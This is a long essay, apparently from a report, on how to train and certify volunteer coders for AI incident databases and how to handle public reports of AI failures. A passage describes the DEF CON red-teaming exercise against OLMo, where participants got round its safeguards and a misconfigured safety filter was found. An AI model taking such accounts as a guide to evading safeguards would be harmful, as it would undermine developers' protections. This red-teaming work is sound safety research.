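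None of the four groups in the table resembles members of the public who might volunteer. The only volunteers had backgrounds in AI research, and they judged how much detail a document contained. Their alphas of 0.75 and 0.83 show that unpaid people can apply a written scale fairly consistently, but not that volunteers without such a background would agree on which part of an AI system had failed.

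A project could fill this gap cheaply. Jiao and colleagues have published their codebook and their codes, so organisers could ask volunteers without AI training to code a few hundred of the same incidents independently. Comparing the volunteers' codes with each other would show whether ordinary readers can apply the definitions consistently, and comparing them with the published codes would show whether volunteers apply the definitions as the researchers did. Organisers should not expect agreement of 0.80 on the kind of failure, because the researchers reached only 0.67. Volunteers who reached 0.60 might be almost as consistent as the research team, while a score of 0.30 would suggest that specialists should code that field.

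## Training, certifying and rechecking contributors

Volunteers who often disagree on their first attempt may agree much more after a few hours of practice, so organisers should train people before deciding that a field needs specialists. Organisers also have to decide when a newcomer can work alone and check whether someone they approved a year ago still follows the rules.

### From the manual to supervised work

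In a sensible training sequence, the newcomer reads the manual, codes worked examples, receives corrections with explanations, codes unseen control items without help, and then codes real reports under review.

The reading should be short, because few people can absorb fifty fields before using any of them. Atherton and McGregor cover what an editor needs for an ordinary submission in two pages, and list the situations that call for the detailed guide, such as a disputed date, a source that may name a child, or a possible merger of two entries. A project that uses CSET's manual could teach the questions about tangible harm first and add intangible harm once coders are comfortable.

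A worked example should show the reasoning as well as the answer. In the Air Canada case, a newcomer who entered the date of the ruling would read why the date of the harm is correct. Some evidence suggests that examples help. *OSINT Research Studios* (Mukhopadhyay, Venkatagiri and Luther, 2024) cites an experiment on complex web searches in which every kind of training worked better than no training, and studying experts' examples improved accuracy the most.

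Corrections should also give reasons. A newcomer who sees only "near harm: wrong" learns less than one who is told that the robot's own safeguard stopped it, because that explanation applies to every later case of the kind. *Assessing data quality in citizen science* (Kosmala, Wiggins and colleagues, 2016) describes BeeWatch, a project in which experts check volunteers' identifications of bees from photographs and tell them the result. This feedback improved the volunteers' accuracy and kept them in the project longer.

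The next batch of control items must be new, as after a pilot. Even new control items tend to be tidier than real reports, because organisers choose items whose answers they can settle. A real article may describe three incidents, or contradict another article about the same event. A reviewer could therefore check all of a newcomer's first 30 real reports, then one in five, and go back to checking every report if mistakes reappear.

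### Tests, supervised practice and track records

Organisers can certify contributors based on a test, a period of supervised practice, or past work. A test is quick and treats everyone alike, but it works only for questions with settled answers. Professionals take such tests too. According to Kosmala and colleagues, an Australian programme that monitors coral reefs considers newly trained professionals proficient once their classifications reach 90% agreement with those of established staff.

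Supervised practice suits research tasks that have no answer key. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained 30 computer science students to investigate questions using public sources such as social media. The students spent half a semester watching demonstrations and practising in teams. They then worked on real cases in five 75-minute sessions, each led by a professional who commented on findings as the teams submitted them. The professionals were a fact-checker, a police officer, a human rights investigator and two journalists.

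This is close to what an incident editor does when tracing the origin of a video or establishing when and where something happened. The professionals found the sessions productive and praised the speed and quality of the submissions. But the researchers ran no performance tests and had no untrained comparison group, so the study cannot show how much the training improved the work. The students also received course credit, which few volunteer projects can offer.

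A track record takes longest to build but gives organisers the most realistic evidence. Half of the AI Incident Database's active editors in 2023 had qualified this way. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, has a more formal version. Its contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts. At first, newcomers can only rate other people's notes. They earn the right to write their own once enough of their ratings have matched the notes' eventual verdicts, and they can lose it if other users repeatedly reject what they write.

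The Community Notes method requires few resources from organisers, because newcomers do useful work while they qualify. But a newcomer's record measures agreement with the eventual verdict, so newcomers lose credit when they are right and most others are wrong.

No project that collects AI failures seems to certify its volunteers formally, although a small one may do so without publishing its test. The AI Incident Database comes closest, but its organisers have not said how many submissions a candidate editor needs or how many mistakes are allowed. Candidates therefore cannot tell how close they are to qualifying, and outsiders do not know what an editor has shown they can do.

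### How often a test gives the wrong result

Suppose a project gives newcomers 20 control items and passes anyone who gets at least 17 right. Some weak coders will pass by luck, and some good ones will fail. If each item is equally hard and the answers are independent, the chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = c to k = n

where n is the number of items, c is the pass mark, p is the contributor's chance of getting an item right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

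A contributor who is right 75% of the time has a 22.5% chance of passing a 20-question test that requires 17 correct answers. A longer test is much less likely to pass weak contributors or fail good ones.

| | 20 items, pass at 17 | 100 items, pass at 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor who is right 75% of the time passes | 23% | 1% |
| Contributor who is right 90% of the time fails | 13% | 4% |

The short test would let through quite a few weak coders. If half of the applicants are right 90% of the time and the other half 75%, about one in five of those who pass will come from the weaker half. Retakes make this worse, because a contributor who is right 75% of the time has a 53% chance of passing within three attempts, even if every attempt uses new items.

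Raising the pass mark excludes more weak coders but also fails more good ones. With a pass mark of 18 out of 20, only 9% of contributors who are 75% accurate pass, but 32% of those who are 90% accurate fail. If an editor will read everything the newcomer codes, the lower mark is better because a weak coder does little damage. The higher mark makes more sense when the codes go straight into a public database.

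The mix of items in a certification test can matter more than the pass mark. In a random sample of 20 reports, perhaps only two would be real incidents, so someone who answered "not an incident" to everything would score 18 and pass without recognising either one. Half of the items should therefore be incidents, and the organisers should require a minimum score on each half.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are unrelated, which is probably wrong. If six of the 20 items depend on the definition of near harm, a newcomer who has misunderstood only that definition could get all six wrong and fail. Organisers should look at which items people miss as well as how many, because this newcomer needs only ten minutes of explanation.

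At five minutes an item, a 100-item test takes more than eight hours, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. A project could instead give a 20-item test and have a second person independently code the newcomer's next 80 reports. Those reports would be real work, and the organisers would still see 100 of the newcomer's decisions before letting them code alone.

### A test that all 32 annotators passed

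Organisers can also learn very little from a long test. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed research on protecting AI systems that look up documents before they answer. Its 32 annotators, who had backgrounds in fields such as machine learning, security and information science, classified papers by what each paper had measured. Before starting, each annotator took a 100-item test with a pass mark of 95%. All 32 passed, with scores from 95% to 98% and a median of 97%.

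All 32 annotators passed, so the test did not separate good coders from bad ones, though it may have been useful practice or confirmed that the researchers had picked capable people. But the scores are surprisingly close together. If every annotator had a 97% chance of getting each item right, about six would have scored 99% or 100%, and two or three would have failed.

One innocent explanation is that nearly all the items were easy and almost everybody missed the same few hard ones. The annotators may also have practised on similar items or taken the test more than once. Outsiders cannot check, because the researchers keep the raw test files confidential to protect the participants, so readers have to take the coordinator's word for the published pass rates. The researchers could publish how many people missed each item and how many attempts they needed while still protecting the annotators.

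The annotators' later work gives a better idea of how useful the test was. Two of them independently coded each paper, and they agreed on the main question, what the paper had measured, for 89.8% of the 118 papers in the final collection (kappa 0.87). This is consistent with the test scores, because two people who are each right about 95% of the time would agree about 90% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated.

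The annotators did less well on other questions. Across the 824 papers they read in full, they agreed only 74.3% of the time about how a paper's evidence related to copyright and similar goals (kappa 0.55). If each paper has one right answer, at least one annotator was wrong about the other 25.7%, so their average accuracy on this question was at most 87%. Yet everyone had scored at least 95% on the test, so its items either were easier than this question or did not cover it. A project should therefore report test scores separately for each kind of question.

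### What training achieved in volunteer science

The clearest evidence on how to train volunteers comes from Gravity Spy, an astronomy project in which volunteers sort images of glitches into about 20 categories. Glitches are bursts of noise picked up by detectors that search for gravitational waves, which are faint distortions of space from events such as merging black holes. *Teaching Citizen Scientists to Categorize Glitches using Machine Learning Guided Training* (Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that assigned 386 volunteers to one of two kinds of training. In one, a machine-learning program chose suitable images and introduced new categories as the volunteer improved. In the other, volunteers received all the material at once.

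Volunteers in the staged training were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 54% for the others. They also classified more images (228 against 121) and took part in slightly more sessions (2.5 against 2). Zooniverse, the platform hosting the project, says a long list of categories might make the task look too daunting to newcomers.

Some of the 36-point gap may have come from an easier task, because someone choosing among a few categories has fewer ways to be wrong than someone choosing among 20. Nesta's *Using deep learning to personalise and improve training of volunteers* credits the improvement to AI, but the experiment changed two things at once, introducing categories gradually and using a program to choose the images. A volunteer project without such a program could still introduce categories gradually and might get much of the benefit. Jackson and colleagues compared two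 ways of training people, so their result doesn't show how much better either group was than untrained volunteers.

Longer training can also help. *Marine Citizen Science and the Conservation of Mediterranean Corals* compares scientists' estimates of the percentage of coral colonies that were damaged with those of volunteers who had one or two days' training. Estimates by volunteers with one day's training varied widely, and some were as low as half the scientists' figure. Estimates by volunteers with two days' training varied almost as little as the scientists'. The three groups' averages did not differ significantly. The second day therefore seems to have made individual volunteers more consistent without changing the average much. That would matter for an incident database, where one person may code a whole country or year.

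Aceves-Bueno, Adeleye and colleagues (2017), in *The Accuracy of Citizen Science Data*, looked for the same effect in 63 ecological and environmental studies. These contained 1,363 comparisons between volunteers' data and reference data, which usually came from professionals. In a statistical model that adjusted for other features of the projects, training was associated with about 22 percentage points more agreement (standard error 5).

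The 22 points are a correlation, and I would not rely on the exact size.

The model explained only about 20% of the variation in agreement. It also has some odd results. For example, volunteers with an economic or health stake in the research scored 68 points higher than others, which is hard to believe as an effect of motivation alone. Only 27 of the studies reported percentage agreement, and comparisons from the same study tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard error suggests. Projects that train volunteers may also be better run in other ways.

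The large project Snapshot Serengeti asks volunteers to identify African animals in photographs from automatic cameras. *A generalized approach for producing, quantifying, and validating citizen science data* reports that the project neither trained nor tested them, yet their combined answers were 97.9% accurate, compared with 85–95% in projects that trained volunteers. The projects asked people to identify different things, and Snapshot Serengeti showed each photograph to between 5 and 25 people, so this comparison does not make training pointless. Newcomers to Snapshot Serengeti were right only 78.5% of the time on their own, according to Kosmala and colleagues.

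Most Snapshot Serengeti volunteers who had classified hundreds of images were more than 90% accurate. Practice probably explains part of this, but people who found the task difficult may also have given up early, which would raise the average among those who stayed. The effect of certification is hard to assess for a similar reason. *Accuracy of long-term volunteer water monitoring data* found excellent agreement between certified volunteers and professionals in a long-running statewide programme, but there was no group of uncertified volunteers for comparison. Certification may have improved the data, or it may only have kept the most committed people.

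Experienced contributors still make some kinds of mistakes. *Identifying, reducing, and communicating uncertainty in community science* describes one study in which recorders with more expertise wrongly reported rare species more often, and another that found no such difference. Both studies found more false reports for rarer species. An experienced incident coder who knows about unusual AI failures might similarly mistake ordinary software faults for them, so the control items should include ordinary faults that look unusual.

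### Where AI failures differ from zebras

Experts make mistakes even on questions with a right answer, such as which animal is in a photograph. Kosmala and colleagues report that experts identifying the Serengeti animals were only 96.6% accurate, mostly because of tiredness and data-entry errors. If a similar share of a project's settled answers is wrong, a contributor who makes no mistakes will still lose three or four marks in 100. A 95% pass mark would leave almost no room for the contributor's own mistakes.

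The correct answers are much less certain for AI failures. Jiao and colleagues' coders disagreed about the kind of failure often enough that a newcomer could fail a test based on one coder's answers by giving another's. In Atherton and colleagues' account, Khoa Lam observed that incidents themselves reflect people's perspectives, values and biases.

Organisers can still test contributors on documented facts, such as the date of a court filing, and explicit rules, such as how to code a robot that shuts itself down. They should have at least two people answer each proposed question independently, and drop any question on which those people still disagree after discussion. Supervised practice is better for the remaining judgements. A reviewer can check whether the newcomer found the relevant passage and gave a defensible reason, without insisting on one answer.

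Incident reports also take longer to review than photographs. At ten minutes per report, a volunteer would need 38 hours to practise on 228 of them, the average number of images that Gravity Spy's staged group classified. Giving every report to 25 people, as Snapshot Serengeti did with some of its photographs, would take more than four hours of volunteer time per report. Incident projects can therefore rely less on repetition to train people, or on large numbers of reviewers to compensate for individual mistakes. According to *The potential for citizen science to produce reliable and useful information*, online materials and quizzes may be enough for simple tasks in ecology, but complex ones need more training and professional supervision.

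A personal stake in the subject may also affect AI reports differently from wildlife counts. A fisherman who depends on a reef has good reason to count its fish correctly. An artist who believes an AI company copied their work may know the subject just as well, but also has a strong view about who is to blame. Such contributors could be excellent at recognising harm and still need a second coder for questions about responsibility.

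### Hidden control items and drift

People's standards can change gradually after they qualify, which is called drift. A coder may forget a rule, start taking shortcuts, or see so many serious cases that a minor one no longer seems to count as harm. Organisers can check for drift with hidden control items. Kosmala and colleagues describe two projects that do something similar. Stardust@home includes images with known answers and shows volunteers their success rate, and Planet Hunters inserts artificial examples.

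Control items are harder to disguise in incident databases, because the records are public. A volunteer who receives a report about Air Canada's chatbot will probably recognise it and can look up its codes. Control items should therefore come from reports the project has coded but not yet published. Organisers also need to replace the items regularly, since contributors who talk to each other will soon identify them.

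Hidden control items are slow to detect a drop in accuracy. Suppose a volunteer codes 100 reports a month, one in 20 of which is a control item, and the volunteer's accuracy falls suddenly from 90% to 75%. Collecting 20 control answers takes four months. If the organisers then retrain anyone who got fewer than 17 right, they have a 77% chance of catching this volunteer. By then, about 95 of the volunteer's 380 ordinary reports will have wrong codes, compared with 38 at the old accuracy. The rule would also send 13% of volunteers whose accuracy is still 90% for unnecessary retraining.

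Making one report in five a control item would shorten the wait to a month, but the volunteer would spend a fifth of their time on reports whose answers the project already has. Double coding some ordinary reports is often a better use of that time. It produces a checked code for a new record, and if one volunteer starts to disagree more often with several colleagues, that suggests the volunteer has drifted.

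However, comparing coders with each other cannot reveal drift that affects all of them. If the whole team slowly becomes stricter about near harm, its members will still agree. To detect this, coders can recode a fixed set of old reports once a year without seeing the earlier codes. The organisers should then check whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

Volunteers can distort a count by getting better at the task as well as by getting worse. According to Kosmala and colleagues, volunteers in a French bird survey counted 4.3% more birds per hour after their first year. An analyst who did not know this could conclude that the bird population was growing. Similarly, if volunteers gradually got better at recognising near harm, near harms would seem to become more common even if AI systems had not changed.

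### Retraining when the rules change

A certificate should name the version of the manual it covers. When organisers change a rule, contributors need a short explanation and perhaps ten new items on that rule, but they don't need to retake the whole test. Without this update, an editor who learned from old records, such as the Air Canada one, could easily keep listing chatbots as developers or deployers.

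When a rule changes, the organisers also have to update the answers to their control items. Otherwise contributors who follow the new rule will be marked wrong, and those who never read it will score well. New evidence can also make an answer outdated even if the rules stay the same, as it would for a control item based on the Uber case.

Refresher training is worth considering even if nothing has changed. Kosmala and colleagues cite a study of local volunteers who monitored tropical resources, with two or three days of initial training and shorter refreshers each year. The volunteers' data were similar in quality to those of professional scientists, but the study as described does not separate the effect of the refreshers from that of the initial training.

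### When contributors use AI tools

A coder may now ask a chatbot to summarise an article, suggest a category or find the date of an event. Atherton and McGregor warn editors about automation bias, the tendency to trust a tool's output without checking it, and tell them to open the source before relying on any citation, quotation, date or web address an AI tool supplies. Editors must also check that a source states that AI produced a piece of media, because an article may report only that someone suspected it or that an unreliable detector flagged it. Before publishing, editors re-read the title and description against the main report.

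Atherton and McGregor used generative AI to help research and draft their guide, and they state that they reviewed the text and remain responsible for it. Contributors could similarly tick a box to disclose whether they used an AI tool and for which fields.

Contributors can easily skip these checks when a summary reads well, so projects should test whether they make them. Organisers could show a contributor 20 articles with AI-written summaries, after changing one important fact in each of ten summaries. One altered summary might give the date of a lawsuit as the date of the harm, and another might describe a suspected deepfake as confirmed. Organisers should record separately how many altered summaries the contributor catches and how many accurate ones they wrongly reject, because with a single accuracy score, someone who approved all 20 without opening an article would get 50%.

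AI tools also weaken the other controls. If newcomers take an online test at home, some may paste the questions into a chatbot, and their scores will then reflect the chatbot's ability more than their own. Double coding can also fail, because two coders who consult the same language model may copy the same mistake. Organisers can check for this by having both kinds of pairs, those who used the same tool and those who used none, code the same reports and comparing their rates of agreement.

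### What certification can cost

Certification can drive away the people a project needs. Jackson and colleagues point out that demanding training may discourage volunteers and take time they could have spent contributing, although people with too little training may find the task too hard and lose interest. The AI Incident Database has only two incident editors, so it would suffer if an eight-hour test put off even one capable candidate.

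A test can also favour people who share its author's opinions. Suppose 100 people apply to code harm, and 40 of them think embarrassing a football referee on television can count as harm. The test author disagrees, and five of the 20 control items involve embarrassment. Those 40 applicants score at most 15 and fail, even if they answer every other item correctly.

Once the test has excluded applicants who code embarrassment differently, the remaining coders will agree about it almost perfectly. Readers of the published agreement figure will think the category is clear, even though two-fifths of the applicants would have coded it differently. If the manual explicitly excludes embarrassment, the organisers can fairly test whether coders follow that rule, but they should word the question so that coders can apply the rule without agreeing with it. If the manual leaves the matter open, the items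 do not belong in the test. The problem is worse for raters who judge whether an answer is offensive, because excluding people who disagree removes information the project may have wanted.

For these reasons, organisers should require certification only for tasks where mistakes are hard to notice or undo, such as coding alone or merging records. People who have not qualified can still submit reports, find missing sources and code alongside someone else. Organisers should also read the answers of those who fail, because when several otherwise accurate applicants give the same "wrong" answer to an item, the answer key may be wrong.

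## Taking in reports from the untrained public

Most people who report an AI failure will probably do it only once. They never see practice items or a reviewer's corrections, so the form has to show them what a useful report contains as they fill it in. Small choices of wording matter. An early version of FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built, used the term "real-world" incidents, which security coordinators found ambiguous. Reporters now state whether harm has already occurred. They also choose the kinds of harm before describing the event, so that they think about who was affected before they start writing.

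### How a report moves through FLARE-AI

The reporter first answers three yes/no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A "yes" to the last stops the ordinary report and brings up directions to the proper authorities. The other two answers are used to sort all other reports into real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards. Someone in Jake Moffatt's position could therefore report the Air Canada chatbot without knowing how security specialists define a vulnerability.

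Later questions depend on earlier answers. If a reporter indicates that nobody could plausibly misuse the flaw, the form omits questions about attackers. Someone who selects psychological harm gets a list of narrower kinds, such as harassment. Reporters rate severity separately for individuals and for society, because a slightly misleading answer may do little harm to one person but a lot across millions. They can answer "unknown" when they can't identify the AI system. Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can fill in up to 30.

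In the eighth and last step, the reporter can download the report as a file in which every answer has a machine-readable label, so an incident database could import it without anyone retyping it. The labels make reports easier to sort but do not make them more accurate. In the example file that Longpre and colleagues publish, the system field names only GPT-3.5-Turbo, while the description says the reporter extracted information from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A program that counted reports by the system field would miss both models.

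The reporter can then choose to send the report to developers, security agencies and incident databases. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that filing separately with a dozen organisations could take a day or more. They write that FLARE-AI delivered reports to only "a few organizations" at its launch in July 2026, but do not give the number.

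Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* names VINCE as one of the connected recipients. The university's CERT Coordination Center uses this platform to help companies deal with security flaws. Experts there will review each report and, if it warrants action, arrange disclosure to the affected developers. This process suits a security flaw that several products share, but it probably would not help a passenger with a refund dispute, who should check that somebody has received the report.

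### What reporters and recipients want

Longpre and colleagues counted the fields in 12 existing reporting systems and found that a reporter has to complete between 4 and 20, depending on the system.

| Form | Required fields | All fields | Accepts anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security form on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
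| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI systems) | 15 | 53 | No |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| FLARE-AI, for comparison | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

These counts are only a rough guide to effort, since copying a headline takes seconds and describing a technical fault may take an hour. The 49 experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted in mid-2025 disagreed about how long report forms should be. Security researchers warned that long forms would put people off. Developers wanted more detail, including the reporter's country, which affects their legal duties, and a way to find the conversation in their logs.

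FLARE-AI makes most of the detail in a report optional. This is reasonable, but a developer can't find the conversation if the reporter skips the field that identifies it. Organisers could test this compromise by giving half of their visitors a short form and half a long one. Suppose 1,000 people get each form. If 400 finish the short form and 30% of their reports are usable, the project gets 120 usable reports. If only 200 finish the long form but 70% of their reports are usable, it gets 140, so a project that counted only submissions would choose the wrong form.

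Nobody has published such a test of FLARE-AI. In the consultations, security researchers and red teamers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found. They objected to unclear terms, the lack of an "unknown" option and having nowhere to explain an uploaded file. Longpre and colleagues changed the form in response, but they do not say how many people took part or how many of the reports were complete.

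The experts came from AI developers, universities, security bodies and similar organisations, so how easily the general public can use the form is largely untested. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effects on reporting rates and on the speed of sorting reports to future research. They also give no measure of how accurate or complete the submitted reports are. Because FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, its builders may also struggle to learn how many people give up halfway through the form.

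### Two hundred reports in two days

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) gives the best account of what happens when many reports arrive at once. It describes, from the reviewers' side, an August 2024 event at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. The 495 participants tested OLMo, an openly available language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and prepared 200 reports. Unless many of them worked in teams, most did not file one.

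The organisers had written documentation for OLMo with deliberately unachievable claims, and participants had to show that the model did not meet them. Staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the company receiving the reports. They judged whether each flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation. According to AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, a report earned money if it led this panel to change the documentation, and participants could appeal to the organisers.

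The panel paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 available. McGregor and colleagues do not report how many of the 200 reports it accepted, but the payments give a rough range. The panel paid $50 for an interesting single example, $500 for a systematic flaw and a $1,000 bonus to one security engineer, who earned $2,350 in all. If it paid no other amounts, it rewarded between 20 and 110 reports, so the acceptance rate could have been from about 10% to 55%.

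Most reports failed at the first stage of review. The most common problem was that they showed only one bad answer of an already familiar kind. A language model can produce a bad answer by chance, so the panel wanted evidence of a pattern. The security engineer began with single examples and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. During the first day the panel introduced $50 payments, which motivated him to continue but also encouraged people to mass-produce examples. At the end of that day the panel stopped paying $50 for single cases of getting around the model's safeguards. The engineer then gathered broader evidence and won two $500 awards.

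Changing the rules halfway probably saved the exercise, but it meant the same report could have earned $50 on the first day and nothing on the second. A project that wants to compare reports over time should instead test its evidence rules on a small group first. It could still thank people for single examples but keep those examples separate from demonstrated patterns.

Another participant, who had a background in policy research, found a flaw without using a technical attack. The documentation implied that OLMo could handle all common uses, which would include legal advice. The participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, and the panel changed the documentation to exclude that use. The Allen Institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documentation that participants were not given. Reviewers can save reporters wasted work by publishing everything they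 will judge a system against.

The software recorded every question and answer, so participants could not present only the failures. The panel spot-checked the records and found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. Participants could not mark each answer "safe" or "unsafe" in the software, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues consider a way to label answers the most valuable feature they could add. The organisers had planned the event in three months and joined four separate pieces of software. With a report template and published examples of successful reports, reviewers would have had much less to explain.

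From the reports, the panel also discovered that it had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than intended, which participants could not have known. For any report about a product, reviewers need to identify the whole system, including filters and settings, because the same model may behave differently in another system.

McGregor and colleagues think the event would have failed without people there to help. Volunteers took the participants' side and talked them through problems with their reports, while specialists advised the panel on subjects such as law. The panel also benefited from the participants' similar backgrounds. Members of the public would send more varied reports, from medical advice to insults in languages the reviewers don't speak. McGregor and colleagues suggest that companies consider prohibiting any use for which they can't judge reports. An incident project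 can't prohibit uses, so it must either keep a list of outside specialists or tell the reporter that it can't assess the case.

### Turning a complaint into a report

Suppose a patient submits this through a public form:

> The AI at my doctor's got my medicine wrong. Somebody is going to die!

The complaint may be justified, but a reviewer can't tell what the AI system did or whether anyone was harmed. After a few questions, the patient could write:

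> On 3 March 2026 I saw my doctor in Leeds. She told me that an AI tool was writing up the appointment. The next day I read the notes online. They listed my warfarin dose as 50 mg a day, but I take 5 mg and said so at the appointment. I phoned the surgery, and a nurse corrected the notes before anyone used them for a prescription. I don't know the name of the tool, or whether the doctor typed the dose herself. I have a screenshot with my name and date of birth covered.

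The second version is longer, but the patient needed no technical knowledge to write it. It separates what the patient saw from what they don't know, and the sentence just before the screenshot identifies what someone else needs to find out. It also explains what prevented the harm, which coders need to know to recognise near harm.

The reviewer should ask open questions, such as "What happened after you noticed?" A leading question, such as "Did the AI invent the dose?", could turn a suspicion into an apparent fact. For the same reason, a form should let reporters mark an answer as known, estimated or unknown. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes a report template with a field for "suspected contributing factors", which members of the public can fill in more honestly than a field for "cause". The template also separates a system's intended use from its actual use. For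 example, if a note-taking tool's errors go straight into prescriptions, the tool may be being used in a way its developer never planned.

### Six checks before accepting a report

The reviewer should first quickly check the report for immediate danger, so that an urgent case is not delayed because the report lacks a date. The table shows the remaining checks applied to the invented warfarin report.

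| Check | What the reviewer asks | Result for the warfarin report |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Could a stranger tell what happened, when and to whom? | Yes, but the tool's name is missing. The patient could ask the surgery. |
| Duplicates | Has anyone reported this event, or the same fault elsewhere? | The reviewer searches for the surgery and for wrong doses in AI-written notes. |
| Source or reproduction | What supports the account? | The screenshot supports the wrong dose but does not show who entered it. |
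| The AI's role | Is it plausible that the AI system contributed? | Yes, but the doctor may have typed the dose, so the role is "suspected". |
| Severity | What harm occurred, and what could have followed? | Nobody was hurt, but a tenfold overdose could have been very serious. |
| Reply | What does the reporter need to know? | The reviewer explains the decision and says which fact would change it. |

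Reports from different surgeries may reveal a recurring fault, so the reviewer should link them without merging them. Copies of one social media post add no new evidence, however many people submit them. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with slightly different wording could flood a system, and suggested using software to compare the reports' meaning. Such software should only propose matches, because two patients with similar complaints may have suffered separate harms.

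Failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence against it. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer 5% of the time and a reviewer asks the same question 20 times, the reviewer has a 36% chance of seeing no dangerous answer. The reviewer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The developer may also have updated the chatbot since the report, in which case no number of attempts would help. The reviewer should record the date, the settings and the number of attempts, and write "not reproduced" rather than "false".

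Reviewers also have to decide how much proof to request. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests requiring documentation in proportion to the severity of the incident. This makes sense for a company with logs and lawyers, but it could backfire for public reporters, since the people with the worst experiences may be the least able to document them. A volunteer project should accept severe reports with little evidence, then spend more of its own time checking them before publication.

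A reply can be short. The DEF CON panel wrote standard responses for the most common problems at the first stage, and gave more specific answers to reports that got further. The reply is the only training a one-time reporter is likely to get after submitting, so if a detail such as the date is missing, asking for it is better than replying "insufficient evidence".

### Investigating a case or relying on public sources

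In August 2026 the patient-safety non-profit ECRI (2026) invited health workers and organisations across the United States to report suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI promises that its clinical and engineering experts will investigate every submission and tell the submitter what they found. If they identify a wider danger, ECRI will warn manufacturers, health providers and regulators. ECRI has run a confidential reporting network for medical devices since 1972.

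The AI Incident Database works mainly from published accounts. Incident 1697, for example, concerns a former California police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman. The editors could base the record on an account of his guilty plea, without having to examine the system or question anyone. Readers can open the source and challenge the record, which would be hard to do with a confidential investigation.

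The database would miss cases like the warfarin error, because no newspaper is likely to cover a wrong dose that a nurse corrected the next morning. An ECRI investigator could ask the clinic for the audio and draft notes, and might discover that the doctor had mistyped the dose. A volunteer editor has no right to see patient records and should not try to get them. A sensible editor would refer the person who reported the error to a health body and record only what the project can support.

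Expert investigation should be better at establishing causes, but ECRI has not published how many AI reports it has received or how long its investigations take. Its announcement also concerns reports from health professionals, who can often describe a device and its setting better than a patient can. Even professionals are often unsure whether they have seen an AI error. In an ECRI survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% believed they had seen a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year, and another 35% did not know. A form that accepts only confirmed AI errors would exclude many of the people an investigator could help.

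### False reports, anonymity and illegal material

Some false reports are honest mistakes, such as blaming an AI tool for a doctor's typing error. Others are made up, perhaps by someone with a grudge or a competing product. Screenshots are easy to edit, and a public project usually lacks the complete logs that protected the DEF CON panel from faked reports. It should therefore not publish an accusation until a second source or the company's own records support it.

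McGregor and colleagues recommend giving contributors a reputation based on their earlier reports. This works for professional bug hunters but not for someone who reports once. If reviewers start with the people who have the best records, they will always read first-time reporters last. Reputation is more useful for deciding how closely to check a frequent contributor's reports than for deciding whom to ignore.

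Only three of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports. Anonymity protects an employee who fears losing a job, but reviewers can't ask an unknown person for a missing date. ECRI instead offers confidentiality, meaning it knows who submitted a report and can reply. A project could offer both, and give anonymous reporters a random case number so they can return to read reviewers' questions. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that AI developers protect researchers who act responsibly. A volunteer project can't promise this protection on a developer's behalf, and should say so beside the contact field.

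Reports can also expose people who never agreed to appear in them. Longpre and colleagues describe automatic scanning for personal information and separate levels of access, so that developers can see technical details that are left out of a public database. Scanning may find a phone number but miss "the only heart surgeon in our town", which also identifies someone. Their example report also includes the reporter's email address. Anyone who downloads such a file and posts it online could accidentally reveal the reporter's identity, so the form should offer a public copy without contact details.

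Possessing or submitting child sexual abuse material may be a crime, even when it is evidence for a report. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this in its form. Child-safety organisations advised Longpre and colleagues to show warnings under several categories of harm, since a reporter might choose "harm to children" rather than "sexualisation". The organisations also recommended sending evidence only to appropriate authorities, such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children or Britain's Internet Watch Foundation.

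FLARE-AI blocks these reports. Some of the experts would have accepted a separate report that named the affected model and left out all descriptions and files. Organisers could then still count these cases, but they would be relying on distressed people to follow the instructions exactly. For a small volunteer project, blocking is safer. Organisers should get legal advice before they accept uploads, and give volunteers a written procedure for handling any file that gets through.

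### Keeping up with the queue

A project that receives 40 reports a week and can review 30 will have 520 waiting after a year, about four months' work. The AI Incident Database created its "issues" category partly to deal with a backlog. In El Destape's *La herramienta que las tecnológicas no quieren que conozcas*, experts warn that FLARE-AI will also have to filter out irrelevant reports. The volume could grow much faster if AI agents start to file reports, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes.

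The DEF CON panel saved time by doing the quickest checks first. Suppose a quick look takes three minutes, a full review takes 45, and 120 of 200 reports need only the quick look. The reviewers then need 70 hours instead of 150. They should still fully review a random sample of the reports they rejected after a quick look, because otherwise nobody will notice if they are throwing out good ones. Publishing the current waiting time would also help reporters decide whether to take an urgent case elsewhere.

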